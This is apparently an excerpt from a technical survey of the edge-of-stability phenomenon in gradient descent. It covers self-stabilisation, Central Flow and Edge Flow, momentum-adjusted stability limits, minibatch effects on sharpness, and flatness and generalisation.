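In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained networks from a random start to a small loss, using full-batch gradient descent with a fixed step size η, and measured the sharpness throughout. The sharpness rose steadily, which they called progressive sharpening, until it reached 2/η and hovered there. During this second phase, the edge of stability, the loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over longer ones. They found the same behaviour across architectures, datasets and loss functions.

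Galli and colleagues also report that, in the same experiments, the step sizes that reached the limit earliest produced the largest spikes in the loss and the fastest training. With still larger steps, training usually diverged.

Litman's identity gives one reason why 2/η appears. Adding it up over a run shows that the average of ρ, weighted by the squared step lengths, equals

2/η − 2(ℓ₀ − ℓ_K)/E

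where ℓ_K is the final loss and E is the sum of the squared step lengths. The total fall in the loss is bounded, so if E grows without limit, the average approaches 2/η. Litman confirmed this in a three-layer network at four step sizes, over 4,000 steps each.

But the identity does not explain why the steps stay long. When the steps are very small, E is about η times the decrease in the loss, so the two terms almost cancel and the average can stay far below 2/η. In a run that converges exponentially, E stays finite. The identity therefore forces the curvature towards 2/η only in runs that keep taking substantial steps.

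### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee proposed a mechanism in 2023 that holds the sharpness near the limit. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, set out its equations before extending them to small batches. Let v be the displacement along the top eigenvector and e the excess sharpness, λ − 2/η. To leading order, one step gives

v ↦ −(1 + ηe)v

e ↦ e + η(A − ½Bv²)

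A = −∇ℓ·∇λ is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness λ. B is the squared length of the part of ∇λ perpendicular to the top eigenvector.

While v is small, A raises the sharpness. Once e is positive, the oscillation grows until ½Bv² exceeds A and the sharpness falls. When e becomes negative, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again. The equilibrium is at e = 0 and v² = 2A/B. Linearising the equations near it gives a slow cycle with a period of about 2π/(η√(2A)) steps. For η = 0.01 and A = 0.25, that is about 890 steps, while v changes sign at every step.

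Damian, Nichani and Lee also proved that the run stays close to a smoother path. Each step of that path is an ordinary gradient step followed by a projection, which keeps the sharpness at or below 2/η and removes the gradient's component along the top eigenvector. The loss falls steadily along this path, which explains why the loss in the actual run falls over the long term. The result holds for on the order of 1/(η√A) steps, roughly the length of one swing of the sharpness, and requires the second-largest eigenvalue to stay clearly below 2/η.

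#### Two sets to expand around

The equations near M are closely related. On M the gradient is zero, so A is zero, and for a model with one output the second equation becomes e ↦ e − ½ηBv². The term −½ηBv² is the fall in sharpness caused by the drift of the foot point. Without A, nothing raises the sharpness again, so it falls until the oscillation dies out. At a flattest minimiser B is also zero, and only the cubic term of the normal form limits the oscillation.

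Damian, Nichani and Lee expand around points where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the gradient has no component along the top eigenvector. In the running example with η = 0.5, these points are the minimisers with sharpness at most 4 and a separate segment of the diagonal from about (−0.71, −0.71) to (0.71, 0.71). The loss on that segment is between 0.125 and 0.5, so this approach can describe training long before an exact fit. However, MacDonald and colleagues point out that the set of stable points need not be a manifold. Expanding around M gives smooth coordinates and convergence rates, but only close to zero loss.

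### Central flows and Edge Flow

In 2025 Cohen, Damian and others turned the idea of a smoother path into a continuous model called Central Flow. It follows gradient flow but projects out any movement that would raise the sharpness above 2/η. It treats the oscillation as random, with mean zero, and at each moment computes the covariance that holds the sharpness at the limit. The model also works when several eigenvalues reach the limit, but each step requires finding the top eigenvectors and solving a matrix optimisation problem. Because the oscillation adjusts instantly in the model, it cannot reproduce the overshoot when the sharpness first reaches 2/η.

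Marion's Edge Flow gives the size of the oscillation its own equation. For a centre c, a direction u that tracks the top eigenvector, and an amplitude a,

dc/dt = −½[∇ℓ(c + au) + ∇ℓ(c − au)]

da/dt = (λ − 2/η)a

with λ measured at c. The amplitude needs time to grow after the sharpness passes 2/η, so the sharpness overshoots and then swings around the limit. At its coarsest setting, simulating Edge Flow costs about three times as much as gradient descent.

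Marion tested Edge Flow on a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, training each once with squared error and once with cross-entropy. The networks had 293,000 to 661,000 parameters and trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes for 2,000 to 4,500 steps. In all six runs, Edge Flow followed the loss and sharpness of gradient descent and reproduced the overshoot. Marion ran Central Flow only for the convolutional network with squared error. In that run, both flows tracked gradient descent well and stayed closer to each other than to the actual iterates.

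The evidence therefore supports the predictions across many architectures, but it is limited for each one because every configuration was run with a single random seed. The timing of the sharpness oscillations also did not match exactly. In the main tests, Marion split each gradient descent step into eight smaller ones, although whole steps gave the best match.

The size of the simulation step also affects the loss spike at the start of the edge-of-stability phase. In a three-layer network trained on 400 images, splitting each step into eight substeps suppressed the spike but left the later sharpness dynamics unchanged. In a related test, gradient descent diverged at η = 0.4, while Edge Flow with four substeps remained stable. A larger minimum amplitude also reduced the spike. Marion suggests adding a little noise along the top eigenvector to reduce the spike in ordinary training, but the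 experiments changed only the simulated flow. A spike at the start of this phase does not by itself mean that training will diverge.

### How momentum moves the limit

With momentum, 2/η is the wrong value to compare the sharpness with. Lee and Lee treat an optimiser as a weighted sum of present and past gradients. Let Q be the sum of the weights, which is 1/(1 − β) for the usual momentum methods. They predict that the sharpness settles at

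2/(ηQΓ)

where the number Γ depends on how the optimiser distributes its weights over time. For the heavy-ball and Nesterov methods, this gives the stability limits from the discussion of momentum. At β = 0.9 they are 3.8/η and 1.36/η, so the same measured sharpness can be far below the limit for one method and above it for the other.

Lee and Lee tested the formula by training with ten optimisers on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps per run, using six step sizes for every factor of ten, starting from 10⁻⁷. At large step sizes, the final sharpness followed the prediction for each optimiser. At smaller ones, the curves for all ten almost coincided when plotted against ηQ, so below the limit the choice of optimiser mattered mainly through its effect on ηQ. Lee and Lee did not test methods that rescale each parameter separately, such as Adam. They also kept the batch size at 4,096, so they did not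 measure how batch size changes the limit.

As ηQ increased, the final sharpness fell, rose, and then fell again, following the stability limit. Part of this pattern reflects training time, since every run had the same number of steps and a smaller ηQ meant less progress along the path of gradient flow. At the largest step sizes, the stability limit was below the initial sharpness, and progressive sharpening did not occur.

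### Minibatches below the limit

Small random batches lower the sharpness at which training settles. Liao and colleagues extended the self-stabilisation equations by adding noise of variance σ² to the gradient along the top eigenvector. The noise enlarges the oscillation, but the sharpness can remain steady only if the mean of v² is still 2A/B. The multiplier 1 + ηe must therefore shrink v slightly at each step, so e is negative. Balancing the noise against this shrinkage gives

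λ ≈ 2/η − ηBσ²/(4A)

Averaging over a batch of b examples divides σ² by b, so the gap should be proportional to 1/b.

They tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, for which 2/η is 200, repeating each run with three to five random seeds:

| Network and batch | Final sharpness |
|---|---|
| Tanh network, full batch | 207.8 |
| Tanh network, batches of 1,000 | 207.4 |
| Tanh network, batches of 50 | 190.8 |
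| Convolutional network, full batch | 202 |
| Convolutional network, batches of 50 | 131 |

In the tanh network, the gap from the full-batch value shrank like b^(−1.27), somewhat faster than predicted. The gap's absolute size is harder to test because it depends strongly on the estimate of A. The derivation also treats A, B and the top eigenvector as constant. The experiments therefore support the direction of the effect and roughly how it scales with batch size, but they don't show that the formula makes precise predictions.

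Batch Sharpness, which Andreyev and Beneventano identified, is the quantity that reaches 2/η in such a run. To compute it, we take the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient and average over many batches. A sharpness of 131 therefore doesn't mean that the step size is well below its limit. The formula for the gap doesn't help on M itself, because A is zero there, and so is the noise if the model fits every example exactly.

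### The part of a run that the near-M theorems cover

MacDonald and Vidal apply their theorems only to the tail end of training, and the measurements help to identify when it begins. If the sharpness at the averaged iterates repeatedly dips and climbs back to 2/η, the term A is still active and the near-M equations are incomplete. MacDonald and Vidal predict that once the run is close enough to M, the sharpness falls and does not return to 2/η.

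How a training run comes within range of the theorems remains open. The running example is consistent with the conjecture of MacDonald and colleagues that this happens during progressive sharpening. Under gradient flow from (0.1, 0.1), the sharpness falls from 0.99 to 0.5, at (0.71, 0.71), and then rises to 2 as the path approaches (1, 1). But in the 2021 experiments the loss kept falling long after the sharpness reached 2/η, so a network may come within range of the theorems much later than the end of sharpening. Gan also notes that the cause of progressive sharpening is unresolved, and that no theory explains why the cubic coefficient b appears to be positive in practical networks.

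We could test the conjecture with the error bound. If the bound holds at the averaged iterates, their distance to M is at most the gradient norm there divided by μ. With μ = 0.02, however, a gradient of norm 0.01 only guarantees a distance of at most 0.5. Small eigenvalues of K can therefore make the test inconclusive even when the run is very close to M.

### Flatness and performance on new data

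Hochreiter and Schmidhuber suggested in 1997 that flat minimisers generalise better, that is, perform better on new data. Keskar and colleagues supported this in 2017, when they found that small batches led to flatter minimisers and better generalisation than large ones. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that seeks flat regions, has also improved test results on many datasets. None of these results isolates flatness as the cause, because changing the batch size or training method changes other things too. Two studies that MacDonald and Vidal cite found that flatness is not sufficient for good generalisation. On the hyperbola, sharpness has no effect on generalisation, because every minimiser gives the same outputs. In the experiments of Galli and colleagues, runs that got stuck near flat saddles generalised poorly, while runs through slightly sharper valleys often combined a very low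 training loss with high test accuracy. This is a reason not to minimise sharpness early in training, but it does not settle whether flatter exact fits are better than sharper ones.
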